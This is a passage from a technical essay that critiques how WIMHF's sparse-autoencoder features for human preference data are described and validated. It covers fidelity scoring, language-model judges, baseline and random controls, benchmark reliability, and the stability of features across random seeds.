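| 0.18 | right on 63%, wrong on 37% | right on 6%, "neither" on 94% |
| 0.33 | right on 73%, wrong on 27% | right on 22%, "neither" on 78% |

A phrase that fits only the strongest pairs, the ones GPT-5 reads, is more worrying. Suppose it fits the strongest 5% of the active pairs, and the judge answers "neither" on the other 95%. If activation strengths are exponentially distributed, the fidelity is 0.63, almost twice WIMHF's average. Even if all the active pairs were equally strong, the fidelity would be $\sqrt{0.05} = 0.22$, which is enough to pass. Yet the reported effect on win rate comes from all the active pairs. Anyone running WIMHF could check for this using the answers the judge already gives, by counting right, wrong and "neither" separately for strong and weak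 activations.

Keeping the best of five candidates also raises the scores if the same judgements are used to choose the winner and to test it. The paper describes no second sample for testing the winner, and it corrects for the number of features rather than the number of candidates. The effect on the significance test is modest. If 32 features meant nothing and all their candidates' correlations were independent, the chance that at least one feature would pass would be about 12% instead of the intended 5%. Correcting for all 160 candidates would raise the threshold from 0.18 to 0.21. The effect on average fidelity is larger. If a feature's five candidates are equally good, choosing the one that happens to score highest adds up to about 0.06, so a true fidelity of 0.27 could be measured as 0.33. Scoring each winner on 300 new pairs would remove the problem, but would require 9,600 judgements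 per dataset on top of the 48,000 that WIMHF already needs.

### Pairs on which the feature is inactive

All 300 sampled pairs have a non-zero activation, so they show how often the phrase holds when the feature is active, but not how often the feature is active when the phrase holds. Here is an invented dataset of 10,000 pairs for the phrase "asks for clarification instead of giving advice".

| | Phrase fits one response more | Phrase fits neither | Total |
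|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Feature inactive | 2,700 | 6,100 | 8,800 |
| Total | 3,600 | 6,400 | 10,000 |

WIMHF samples from the first row, where the phrase fits 75% of the time. If the activations are equally strong and the judge never picks the wrong side, the fidelity is $\sqrt{0.75} = 0.87$. But the feature misses 2,700 of the 3,600 pairs in which one response asks for clarification, so the correlation over all 10,000 pairs is only 0.43. If the feature had missed none, that correlation would also be 0.87. The fidelity score is therefore the same for a feature that captures the whole concept and one that captures a quarter of it.

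The missing pairs matter because WIMHF also leaves them out when it computes the effect on win rate. If a developer read that responses asking for clarification lose 15 points, that figure would cover only a quarter of such responses, and the other three-quarters might fare differently.

One of WIMHF's own checks gives some indication of how often the descriptions fit pairs where their features are inactive. In part of Community Alignment, annotators wrote down why they chose a response. For 5,000 pairs, a judge compared each explanation with the descriptions of the pair's four active features and found at least one match 60.4% of the time. With four randomly chosen inactive features, it found a match 33.3% of the time. If the four comparisons are independent, a single active feature matches about 21% of the time and a single inactive one about 10%. The active features clearly do better,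 but the matches for inactive features mean that either the judge was lenient or many of the descriptions are broad enough to fit pairs on which their features are zero.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and grades the evidence for a feature's description. A label based only on selected activating examples has weak evidence. Predicting activation on new examples, both active and inactive, is moderate evidence. Strong evidence requires hard negatives (examples that resemble the concept but lack it) and a description that doesn't fit similar features equally well. WIMHF's fidelity score falls between weak and moderate. It is a real test because the judge has to get the direction right on new pairs, but it includes no pairs on which the feature is inactive.

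Similar features are common in HH-RLHF. One training run produced features described as "asks for more details or clarification instead of giving substantive advice", "questions the user's intentions and motives instead of addressing the request" and "does not straightforwardly answer or provide concrete advice". A judge using the third description would probably predict the activations of the other two features quite well.

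To deal with both problems, the judge could label the same 1,000 random pairs with each of the 32 winning phrases, whether or not the features are active on those pairs. This takes 32,000 judgements, fewer than WIMHF uses on its candidates, and gives the correlation between every phrase and every feature. A specific phrase should correlate best with its own feature, by a clear margin. An average feature would be active on about 125 of the 1,000 pairs, and the rest would show how many pairs fit its phrase without activating it.

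### Language models as judges

All of this assumes that the judge applies a phrase as a person would. Topic modellers began testing this seriously in 2023. In *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the 300 topics from the 2021 comparison of LDA, D-VAE and ETM, for which thousands of human answers already existed. ChatGPT's ratings of how related a topic's words are had a rank correlation of 0.59 with people's ratings, compared with 0.44 for NPMI at its best setting and 0.65 between people.

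A judge can match people's average accuracy and still be a poor guide to which topics are good. On word intrusion, ChatGPT found 72.2% of the intruders and people found 71.2%, but they often succeeded on different topics. The correlation between their accuracy across topics was only 0.36, slightly below the 0.40 for NPMI and far below the human ceiling of 0.64.

Stammbach and colleagues also used ChatGPT to help choose between topic models. The consistency of the labels ChatGPT gave to each topic's documents tracked how well a model matched known categories, but its ratings of the word lists did not. This favours WIMHF's approach, in which the judge reads the texts themselves.

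The closest parallel to fidelity in topic modelling is in *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025). An annotator reads seven documents and 15 keywords from a topic, writes a label, and then rates from 1 to 5 how well seven more documents fit it. These cover the full range of the topic's strength and always include one with almost none of the topic, so the design has the inactive examples that WIMHF lacks. In a later ranking task, the researchers planted an Amazon review of kitchen sponges and used it to discard careless annotators. As a positive control, they built six groups of documents from Wikipedia's category labels. Annotators agreed more on these (0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) than on topics from LDA (0.71) or two newer models (0.55 and 0.57), so the researchers could attribute low agreement to the topics and not to the task.

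GPT-4o mini then did the same tasks. On the fit ratings for single documents, it had a 56% probability of being at least as good as a randomly chosen annotator for Wikipedia articles, and 65% for summaries of US bills. The test gives the model a small allowance because people cost more. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored 22% and 30%. Language models did less well at ranking whole topics from good to bad. Almost all their correlations with people's rankings were below 0.5, though single annotators did no better. Hoyle and colleagues add that the model replaces only one annotator, while disagreement among several annotators is a strong sign of a bad topic.

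Newer agreement figures for tasks like WIMHF's are fairly high. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a judge decided whether a chatbot's response broke a written rule. After correction for chance, the judge agreed with people at 0.71 and people agreed with each other at 0.76. Yoshida, Ohsawa and colleagues (2026), in *Proposing Topic Models and Evaluation Frameworks for Analyzing Associations with External Outcomes*, report agreement of 0.90 on whether a topic's label fits its documents and 0.73 on whether the label is specific. These figures are for the average of two raters, and the equivalents for a single rater are about 0.81 and 0.57. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), which builds topic models on SAE features, also found strong agreement when a judge and people compared the topics that different models assign to a document.

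So a current model can probably tell whether one response asks for clarification more than another. It may do worse with vague phrases, and Yoshida's judge and raters agreed least on specificity.

### When one model family writes and grades

WIMHF's writer and judge are both GPT-5 models, and some evidence suggests that judges treat model families differently. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that, compared with people, a judge overrated work produced with GPT models by 0.33 points and work produced with Claude models by 0.16. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), models that rated summaries of themes agreed more with each other than with people, and sometimes called a theme "completely aligned" where people noticed a mismatch.

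A lenient judge that answers +1 to everything can't raise a fidelity score, because labels that don't vary can't correlate with the activations. But the score can be misleadingly high when the model that writes a description and the model that judges it share a reading that people don't. For example, if GPT-5 writes "doesn't provide concrete information" for a feature that tracks refusals, and GPT-5-mini also takes the phrase to mean refusals, the fidelity will be high, but a developer will think of vague answers. Yoshida and colleagues guarded against such effects by grading with a Gemini model, because a GPT model had helped to build their topics, and *EUDAIMONIA* rescored its responses with judges from two other companies. Neither step replaces having people label a few hundred pairs, since models from different companies may still share a reading that people don't.

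Response length can also give a meaningless description a good fidelity score. An unsure judge may tend to pick the longer response, since it contains more of most things. If the difference in length correlates at 0.4 with a feature's activations and at 0.5 with the judge's labels, then length alone produces a fidelity of $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.20$, which is enough to pass. WIMHF controls for length when it predicts people's choices, but not when it computes fidelity, which is a plain correlation. Holding length constant there would take one more line of code.

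### Principal components and raw dimensions

A fidelity of 0.33 is hard to interpret without knowing what a worthless feature would score. In 2009, AlSumait and colleagues used such reference points for topic models, ranking LDA topics by their distance from several kinds of junk topic. One kind gives every word the same probability, another copies the word frequencies of the whole collection, and a third is spread evenly over all documents.

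Movva and colleagues compared their SAE features with raw embedding dimensions and with the top principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. They used the same steps to describe and score all three sets.

| Features | Mean fidelity | Passing, of 32 | Passing and distinct from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Raw dimensions | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
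| Principal components | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

The last row suggests that few of the SAE's passes are luck, because the best-of-five rule gave the principal components the same advantage and only five passed. The row for raw dimensions is less reassuring, because two in five pass even though nobody designed the coordinates of a text embedding to mean anything.

The comparison may also be unfair to the simpler features. An SAE feature is zero on about 88% of pairs, so its 300 scored pairs come from the 12% or so where it is strongest. A raw dimension or a principal component is almost never exactly zero, so the same rule draws its 300 pairs from the whole dataset, including many where it is close to zero and its sign means little. The paper doesn't mention a cut-off to correct for this.

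The handicap could be large. If a control feature's values follow a bell curve and the judge's labels depend on them linearly, keeping only the strongest eighth of the pairs quadruples the variance of the values, and a correlation of $r$ becomes $2r/\sqrt{1+3r^2}$. The principal components' score would rise from 0.13 to 0.25, and the raw dimensions' score from 0.20 to 0.38, above the SAE's 0.33. Real embeddings won't follow these assumptions exactly, so this doesn't show that raw dimensions are better. But we can't tell from the table whether the SAE finds more readable directions or merely picks out the pairs on which any direction is easiest to read. Setting each control feature to zero outside its strongest 12.5% of pairs and rescoring it would answer this.

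Another baseline, Inverse Constitutional AI by Findeis and colleagues, uses no embeddings. It has a language model propose principles that explain people's choices. According to Movva and colleagues, WIMHF found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including the unsafe ones in LMArena that Inverse Constitutional AI missed. This is good evidence that the pipeline is productive, but weaker evidence that each phrase describes its feature, because a feature can predict choices even if its phrase is imprecise.

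### Random networks and frozen features

The best-known controls come from SAEs trained on the internal states of language models, where researchers score descriptions in much the same way. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. A judge then used each feature's description to tell correctly marked excerpts from wrongly marked ones. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a further control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector.

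One explanation is that text is already sparse. Most words are rare, and a random network still gives the same word a similar vector each time, so an SAE can find a feature such as "the word *deadline*" and a judge can easily confirm it. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as expected if features became more abstract, but not in the random models. The description scores did not reflect this difference.

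Other results are more favourable to the scores. Heap and colleagues found lower scores for the random versions of small models. They also cite earlier work in which description scores separated trained from random one-layer models, and in which SAEs extracted far more structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one control, the decoder's directions stay at their random starting values while the rest of the SAE learns. Another freezes the encoder, so that chance determines what each feature responds to. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, lets the directions move but keeps their cosine similarity with the starting values at 0.8 or more. The SAEs had 73,728 features and were trained on the internal states of Gemma-2-2B.

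For 200 features of each kind, one copy of GPT-4o mini wrote a description from up to 15 strong examples, and a second copy used the description to separate 50 texts that activated the feature from 50 that didn't. The second copy averaged 90% correct for trained features and 88% for soft-frozen ones. Another test measured how well the best single feature detects a known concept, such as a text's language or sentiment. The trained SAE and the one with a fully frozen decoder both scored 70%.

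Training can still change the directions in the soft-frozen control substantially. A direction of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular component of length 0.6, which training can choose. The stricter controls did clearly worse on several measures. For one type of SAE, trained versions explained 85% of the variance in the model's states, soft-frozen versions 79%, versions with frozen encoders 60% and versions with fully frozen decoders 58%. Only about 30% of the features with a frozen encoder had descriptions that were right more than 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Description scores therefore fall when features are thoroughly random, but they barely change when the directions are mostly random and partly learned.

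In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known directions. Each vector had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 of those directions. When all directions were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three directions, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When some directions were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the common ones. WIMHF uses a BatchTopK SAE with a Matryoshka loss, and both types were among the poor performers. But WIMHF learns far fewer features (32) than it has dimensions (1,536), whereas the artificial data had far more directions than dimensions, so these recovery rates probably don't carry over. Even so, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that WIMHF's SAE has found the right features.

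### How reliable the benchmarks are

SAEBench is the standard collection of tests for SAEs trained on language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of its measures by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds, tracking scores during training, and comparing scores with the truth on artificial data. Two measures failed badly, both of which test the effect of deleting the features most closely tied to a concept. Their scores could fall during training, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one, and one of them was negatively correlated with the truth at some settings.

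The description score varied little between runs. Its mean over five runs was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004, so a difference of 0.016 between two single runs is probably real. By that measure, the gap between 90% and 88% in the frozen-decoder experiment is borderline, especially because it comes from a single run with 200 features.

The description score, which is the closest to WIMHF's fidelity, is repeatable, but nobody has shown that it increases with the quality of an SAE. Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants by more than chance would, and the description score was not one of them. The best of the non-reconstruction measures tested single features against labels from 113 datasets. Different measures ranked SAEs this similar almost independently, with an average rank correlation of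 0.08. Chanin also couldn't check the description score against the truth, because artificial features have no verbal meaning for a language model to describe.

### Controls for features learned from embeddings

WIMHF takes little enough compute to run several times, so it could routinely include controls. Three controls seem well suited to features over text embeddings.

| Control | How to make it | What an equally good score would mean |
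|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairs | Reassign each feature's activations to pairs at random, then write, select and score the phrases as usual | The procedure passes descriptions of nothing |
| Random directions | Replace the 32 learned directions with random ones, and keep each one's strongest 12.5% of pairs | Training the SAE didn't make the features more readable |
| Untrained embedder | Embed the responses with a network whose parameters are random, then train an SAE as usual | Vocabulary and formatting are enough to produce such features |

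Shuffling tests the whole procedure, including the best-of-five rule and the instruction telling GPT-5 that the five pairs differ along a single axis. GPT-5 will presumably produce phrases even for five unrelated pairs. If more than a very few of those phrases pass, the scoring is faulty.

Embedding differences vary much more in some directions than in others, so a random direction drawn uniformly from all 1,536 dimensions would lie mostly in directions where they vary little. Korznikov and colleagues addressed the same problem by also drawing random directions that match the covariance of the data, which are a harder and fairer control.

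An untrained embedder requires an open model, because OpenAI doesn't publish the parameters of text-embedding-3-small. Embeddings from an untrained network should still reflect which words a response contains, so this control approximates what a topic model could have found from word counts. A high score would not discredit a feature, because a random network can probably detect some real differences between responses, such as Markdown headings, from the symbols alone. But if "expresses uncertainty/deflects instead of a direct answer" appeared just as clearly without a trained embedder, that would suggest the feature follows a few stock phrases.

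### Replies from defenders of SAEs

Defenders can point out that the two sets of random controls address a different claim. Researchers who train SAEs on a language model's internal states usually want to know how that model works, and a feature that also appears in a random network is poor evidence of anything the model learned. WIMHF makes no claim about how the embedder works. If a random direction separates refusals from answers and its description predicts this on new pairs, the dataset contains refusals and the description is correct. Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that SAEs fail to capture what trained models have learned, and Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

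These results are also consistent with Peng and colleagues' argument that SAEs are for discovering unknown concepts, and Lamsiyah and colleagues accept discovery as a legitimate use. On this view, a description is a suggestion about where to look. Movva and colleagues likewise call their own descriptions "only a starting point" and advise users to read pairs with a range of activations. A lenient test is reasonable for suggestions, because a strict one might hide a good suggestion and a developer who reads twenty pairs will soon discard a bad one.

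The defence works for single features, but WIMHF also presents its 32 features as an account of how a dataset's responses differ, and draws conclusions from features that appear in one dataset's list but not in another's. Random directions could produce a list of true statements about the responses that omits the main differences between them. Treating the list as an account of those differences requires evidence that the data determined which 32 directions the SAE learned, which a fidelity score computed one feature at a time can't provide.

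## Stability across random seeds

An SAE starts training with random numbers in its two matrices, and a setting called the seed determines which ones. Training again with only the seed changed produces a second list of 32 features. If the data determine the features, the two lists should agree. In *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022) compare this to a check used in manual content analysis, in which one person sorts the same texts into categories twice, a long time apart. If the two sets of categories differ, there is reason to doubt both.

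### Why reruns differ

SAE training ends when small changes to the directions no longer reduce the loss. There are usually many such end points with nearly equal losses, and the starting values determine which one training reaches. Topic models have the same problem, which Roberts, Stewart and Tingley discuss in their 2016 chapter *Navigating the Local Modes of Big Data*. A local mode is a solution that no small change improves.

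Some end points have exactly the same loss. Suppose that the responses in a pair can differ in three equally common ways: one of them refuses, uses a list or asks a question. Each pair shows one of these differences, with strength 1, and the three directions lie in a plane at 0°, 60° and 120°. The SAE has only two features, one of which can be active per pair. (Activations have signs, as in WIMHF, so a direction and its opposite count as the same feature.) The average loss is lowest when one concept has its own feature and the other feature lies halfway between the remaining two concepts, 30° from each. The loss is then 0 for the first concept and $\sin^2 30° = 0.25$ for the other two, or 0.17 on average. By symmetry, this average is the same whichever concept has its own feature.

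| | Direction | What activates the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Run A, feature 1 | 0° | Refusals |
| Run A, feature 2 | 90° | Lists and questions |
| Run B, feature 1 | 60° | Lists |
| Run B, feature 2 | 150° | Questions and refusals |

Both runs have the same loss, but no concept has its own feature in both.

Features can also rotate between seeds. If refusals in a dataset always come with an apology, any two different directions in the plane of those two concepts reconstruct such pairs equally well. The original directions have an advantage only on pairs that show one trait without the other, because they reconstruct those pairs with one active feature instead of two. An SAE with a spare feature may also split a concept. One run might divide "asks for clarification" into asking what the user means and asking why, while another divides refusals.

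### Topic models across runs

Belford, Mac Namee and Greene (2017), in *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization*, fitted LDA 100 times to each of ten text collections, changing only the seed. They did the same with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a table of word weights per document by the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers. The texts had human category labels, and each model got as many topics as there were categories. They compared the runs with three measures:

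- **Descriptor set difference** pools the top ten words of all topics in each run and counts the words that appear in only one of the two pools, relative to the number of topics times ten. Identical pools score 0.
- **Term stability** pairs each topic in one run with a topic in the other. For each pair, it divides the number of shared top words by the number of distinct words in the two lists together, and then averages. Identical lists score 1.
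- **Partition stability** assigns every document to its largest topic and measures how well one run's grouping predicts the other's, using normalised mutual information. Identical groupings score 1.

The table gives the range of the average scores over the ten collections.

| Measure | LDA | NMF, random start | NMF, K-Fold ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptor set difference | 0.14 to 0.47 | 0.12 to 0.42 | 0.00 to 0.05 |
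| Term stability | 0.53 to 0.86 | 0.64 to 0.88 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| Partition stability | 0.63 to 0.89 | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.96 to 1.00 |

LDA's lowest term stability was 0.53, on a collection of *New York Times* articles, which means that matched topics shared about seven of their ten top words. One run's sports topic included "yankees", "mets" and "nets", while another's included "coach", "players" and "football". A reader would probably call both topics "sport", but the LDA runs also grouped the articles differently, with no identical groupings among the 4,950 possible pairs of runs.

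The last column shows Belford and colleagues' proposed remedy. They divide the collection into ten parts, leave out each part in turn, and fit NMF to the rest from a calculated starting point instead of a random one. They do this for ten different divisions, which gives 100 models. They then stack the topics from all 100 into one table and factorise it to get the final topics.

The calculated starting point alone gave perfect term stability on eight of the ten collections, but a procedure with no randomness gives the same topics every time, whether they are good or bad. Always using seed 0 would also give a perfect score. Belford and colleagues call this "redundant stability". The ensemble's stability is more informative because its members come from different parts of the collection, although any two of those parts overlap heavily.

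Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with four neural topic models on Wikipedia articles and summaries of US bills. They ran each model ten times for every combination of collection, vocabulary size and number of topics. On a scale where 0 means the matched topics rank their words identically, the average distance between runs was 0.22 to 0.41 for LDA and 0.38 to 0.84 for the neural models. They changed the training settings as well as the seed, so part of the gap reflects sensitivity to settings. With fixed settings, the neural models became more stable but were still less stable than LDA in most cases. They also surveyed 35 papers that introduced neural topic models between 2019 and 2022 and found none that had compared the models' stability.

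The rankings of documents were much less stable than the rankings of words. Even for LDA, the average distance between document rankings was 0.62 to 0.80. This is a bad sign for WIMHF, because its features have no word lists and GPT-5 names them from five pairs near the top of such a ranking.

Hoyle and colleagues also combined the ten runs by grouping similar topics and averaging each group. The combined topics agreed with human categories better than the median run in 97% of comparisons, and better than the worst run in all of them.

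### Matching the features of two runs

The order of an SAE's features is arbitrary, so feature 7 in one run has no special connection to feature 7 in another. To compare two runs, one has to match their features:

1. Choose a measure of similarity and calculate it for every feature of run A with every feature of run B. For WIMHF this gives a table of 32 by 32 numbers.
2. Match the features. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each feature of run A the most similar feature of run B, even if another feature already has it. One-to-one matching uses each feature of run B only once and picks the combination with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian method finds efficiently.
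3. Count the matches above a threshold, often 0.7.

Here is a case with three features in each run.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A3 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs all three features of run A with B1, at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, so all three count as found again. The best one-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.95. Only one of these pairs is above 0.7, because run A has three versions of something that run B has once, and B2 and B3 have no good counterpart in run A. Nearest-neighbour matching from B to A would have shown this too, since only one feature of run B has a match above 0.7.

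The choice of similarity matters just as much. Researchers can compare the features' directions, their activations on the same texts, or their descriptions. Descriptions are the weakest basis because a short phrase fits many features. Suppose that two features are each active on 1,250 of 10,000 pairs, always with the same strength, and that they share only 250 of those pairs, on which their signs agree. If GPT-5 writes "asks for clarification" for both, their descriptions match perfectly. But the correlation between their activations is only $250/1{,}250 = 0.2$, because four-fifths of the pairs that activate one don't activate the other. Correlating activations is therefore the stricter test. It also takes every pair into account, whereas a description comes from only five. (The absolute value of the correlation is the one to use, because the sign of a WIMHF feature is arbitrary.)

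Comparing directions can also overstate how well features match. In the example with refusals, lists and questions, run A's refusal feature is 30° from the feature that run B uses for both questions and refusals, so their cosine similarity is 0.87. Run A's mixed feature is also 30° from run B's list feature. At a threshold of 0.7, both of run A's features count as found again under either matching rule. The correlation between activations is lower, at 0.71 for the refusal feature, but still just above the threshold. Features that pass a threshold of 0.7 are related, but we would need a higher threshold to claim that they are the same feature.

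### Evidence from large SAEs

For SAEs trained on the internal states of language models, the share of features that recur across seeds varies widely. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and found that different seeds shared only 30% of them. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break down the model's states, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

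In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each feature reappears across runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. All the SAEs received the same data in the same order, so only their starting values differed. A feature counted as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 SAEs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training reduced the share of unstable features, but the share levelled off at around 8%.

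The unstable features mattered little individually. Deleting a random set of them barely worsened the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, while deleting a quarter as many stable features had a much larger effect. Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones, and their descriptions tended to concern surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

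Yet the unstable features aren't just noise. Their individual directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same subspace, meaning the region one can reach by combining them. To show how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial 32-dimensional data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, because many different sets of directions describe a plane equally well.

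They also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random parameters. Descriptions of those features could still score highly, much as Heap and colleagues found for other models, but few of the features were stable across seeds. Checking seed stability can therefore reveal a failure that doesn't show up in description scores.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tested one remedy, a penalty on large weights, on TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They counted a feature as shared only if one-to-one matchings of the encoders and of the decoders agreed and both similarities exceeded 0.7. The penalty raised the share of such features from under 2% to about 35% of the features still in use. But most features had dropped out of use, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 in one setting. If the 35% applies there, the number of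 shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller improvement than the rise in percentage. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an SAE with fewer features to begin with would do about as well.

Even without the penalty, the results of these studies are far apart:

| SAE | When a feature counts as found again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2, 16,384 features | Nearest direction at 0.7 or more | 75% |
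| Jedryszek and Crook, Pythia-70M, 16,384 features | Nearest direction above 0.7 | under 10% |
| Jedryszek and Crook, same SAEs | Encoder and decoder both match one to one above 0.7 | under 2% |

The first two rows use almost the same rule and the same number of features. The model, the layer and the training must account for most of the difference, so nobody can infer the stability of a new SAE from someone else's results.

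### What may differ with 32 features

WIMHF's features may be more stable than these, partly because they are active more often. In GPT-2, frequent features tended to reappear across seeds, and the stable ones were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, while an average WIMHF feature is active on 12.5% of pairs. WIMHF also has only 32 features, which should help if Jedryszek and Crook are right that most of their improvement comes from using fewer features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that training one SAE for several sparsity limits at once cut the share of unstable features from about 10% to 3%. WIMHF's Matryoshka loss imposes a similar kind of order on the features by training the first eight to reconstruct the data on their own.

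Other differences suggest that WIMHF's SAE is less stable. If a dataset's responses differ in more than 32 ways, the SAE has to merge or omit some of those differences, and which ones may depend on the seed, as it did with three concepts and two features. Signed activations probably reduce stability further, because an ordinary SAE can only add its features together, which rules out many rotations, whereas WIMHF's SAE can also subtract them. WIMHF also uses the BatchTopK rule, which was no more stable than TopK in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison. The preference datasets are also small compared with the billion tokens used to train the SAEs in that comparison, so rarer differences may have too few examples to determine a direction.

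### WIMHF's seed test

Movva and colleagues tested seed stability on one dataset, HH-RLHF. They trained two SAEs with different seeds, embedded the description of every feature, and matched each feature from one run to its nearest neighbour in the other. They report that for a randomly chosen feature "there is generally a highly similar analogue in the other run", and print five matched pairs. In one pair, both features are about one response asking for clarification while the other gives advice or information. In another, both are about refusing to produce harmful or offensive content.

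The paper gives no overall figure, such as the average similarity or the share of features with a close match, and no chance level. It also doesn't say how the authors chose the five pairs. Even if the pairs are a random sample and all of them are true matches, the 95% interval for the share of features that reappear runs from 57% to 100%.

They also compared descriptions by nearest neighbour, the most lenient combination of similarity and matching rule. Close matches are especially easy to find in HH-RLHF because many of its features are similar. Six of the 24 accepted descriptions contain the word "clarification" or "clarifying", and all five printed pairs concern either refusing harmful requests or failing to give a direct answer. A feature that had vanished from run B could therefore still have a close match there. None of the printed pairs includes a more distinctive feature, such as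 mentioning children or referring to robots and aliens, for which a match would be better evidence of stability.

Even within a single run, similar wording doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. In HH-RLHF, the feature "provides direct advice/content instead of asking clarifying questions" has an effect of +7 points on the win rate, and the feature "asks for clarification instead of providing substantive info/advice" has an effect of +3 points. The descriptions are opposites, so the effects should have opposite signs. Either the two features respond to different kinds of clarifying question, or at least one description is inaccurate. We can't tell which by comparing descriptions, but the correlation between the two features' activations would help.

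The other datasets could easily have provided a chance level for matches between seeds. PRISM has a feature for "expresses uncertainty instead of answering", which closely matches HH-RLHF's "expresses uncertainty/deflects instead of giving a direct, specific answer". They come from separate SAEs trained on different texts, so they can't be the same feature found twice. If HH-RLHF descriptions match those from PRISM nearly as well as they match those from a second HH-RLHF run, the matches between seeds mostly show that chatbot responses in any dataset differ in a few familiar ways.

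WIMHF's two runs may well have agreed closely. The published comparison can't show that they did, but it isn't evidence that the features are unstable either.

### More runs

One rerun shows only whether a feature reappeared that time, which is little evidence of how reliably it reappears. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals for the probability that a feature reappears in a new run.

| Reruns | Reappearances | 95% interval |
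|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.21 to 1.00 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.38 to 0.96 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| 30 | 24 | 0.63 to 0.90 |
| 95 | 76 | 0.71 to 0.87 |

Ten reruns are enough to separate features that nearly always reappear from those that rarely do, but not to distinguish a feature that reappears half the time from one that reappears nine times in ten. Thirty reruns would be better, and they are practical because the SAE is small, the embeddings already exist, and matching features by their activations doesn't require a language model to write descriptions.

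When a feature from run A has no close match in run B, it's worth checking whether its direction still lies in the space spanned by run B's 32 directions. Let $w$ be the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and let $P_B$ be the projection onto that space. Then $\|P_B w\|^2$ is the share of the direction that run B can reproduce by combining its own features. In the example with three concepts, it is 1 for both of run A's features, even though neither has an exact counterpart in run B. A high value with no close match means that the data determined the subspace but not the individual directions within it, so the feature's name describes one of several equally good ways to divide up the differences.

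The similarity expected by chance depends on the space in which the features lie. Random directions in 1,536 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. But if the features from both runs lie in the same 32-dimensional subspace, a random direction's nearest neighbour among 32 others has a similarity of about 0.4. Embedding differences are also spread unevenly, which raises the chance level further, so covariance-matched random directions, like those of Korznikov and colleagues, would again be the fairer baseline.

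Changing only the seed doesn't test whether a different sample of conversations would give the same features. Training some of the reruns on random halves of the dataset would test both kinds of stability at once.

### Repeatability and recovery

A feature that reappears in all 30 reruns could still be wrong, because every run used the same texts, embedder, number of features and loss, and so could share the same error. Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability is not recovery*, tested this for LDA on data with known topics. They defined ten topics and used LDA's own generative process to produce 50 artificial collections of 1,000 documents each. They then fitted LDA to each collection 50 times with different seeds. They repeated this for five kinds of topic, ranging from completely separate vocabularies to heavily overlapping ones.

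For each collection, they compared the first run with the other 49, and also compared all the runs with the true topics. If $\bar m$ is the mean of the similarity scores and $\mathrm{var}(m)$ their variance, the instability of a collection is

$$\sqrt{(\bar m - 1)^2 + \mathrm{var}(m)^2},$$

which is 0 for perfect and constant agreement. The variance of scores between 0 and 1 is usually small, so the result is close to one minus the average similarity. With a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.01, for example, it is 0.2002.

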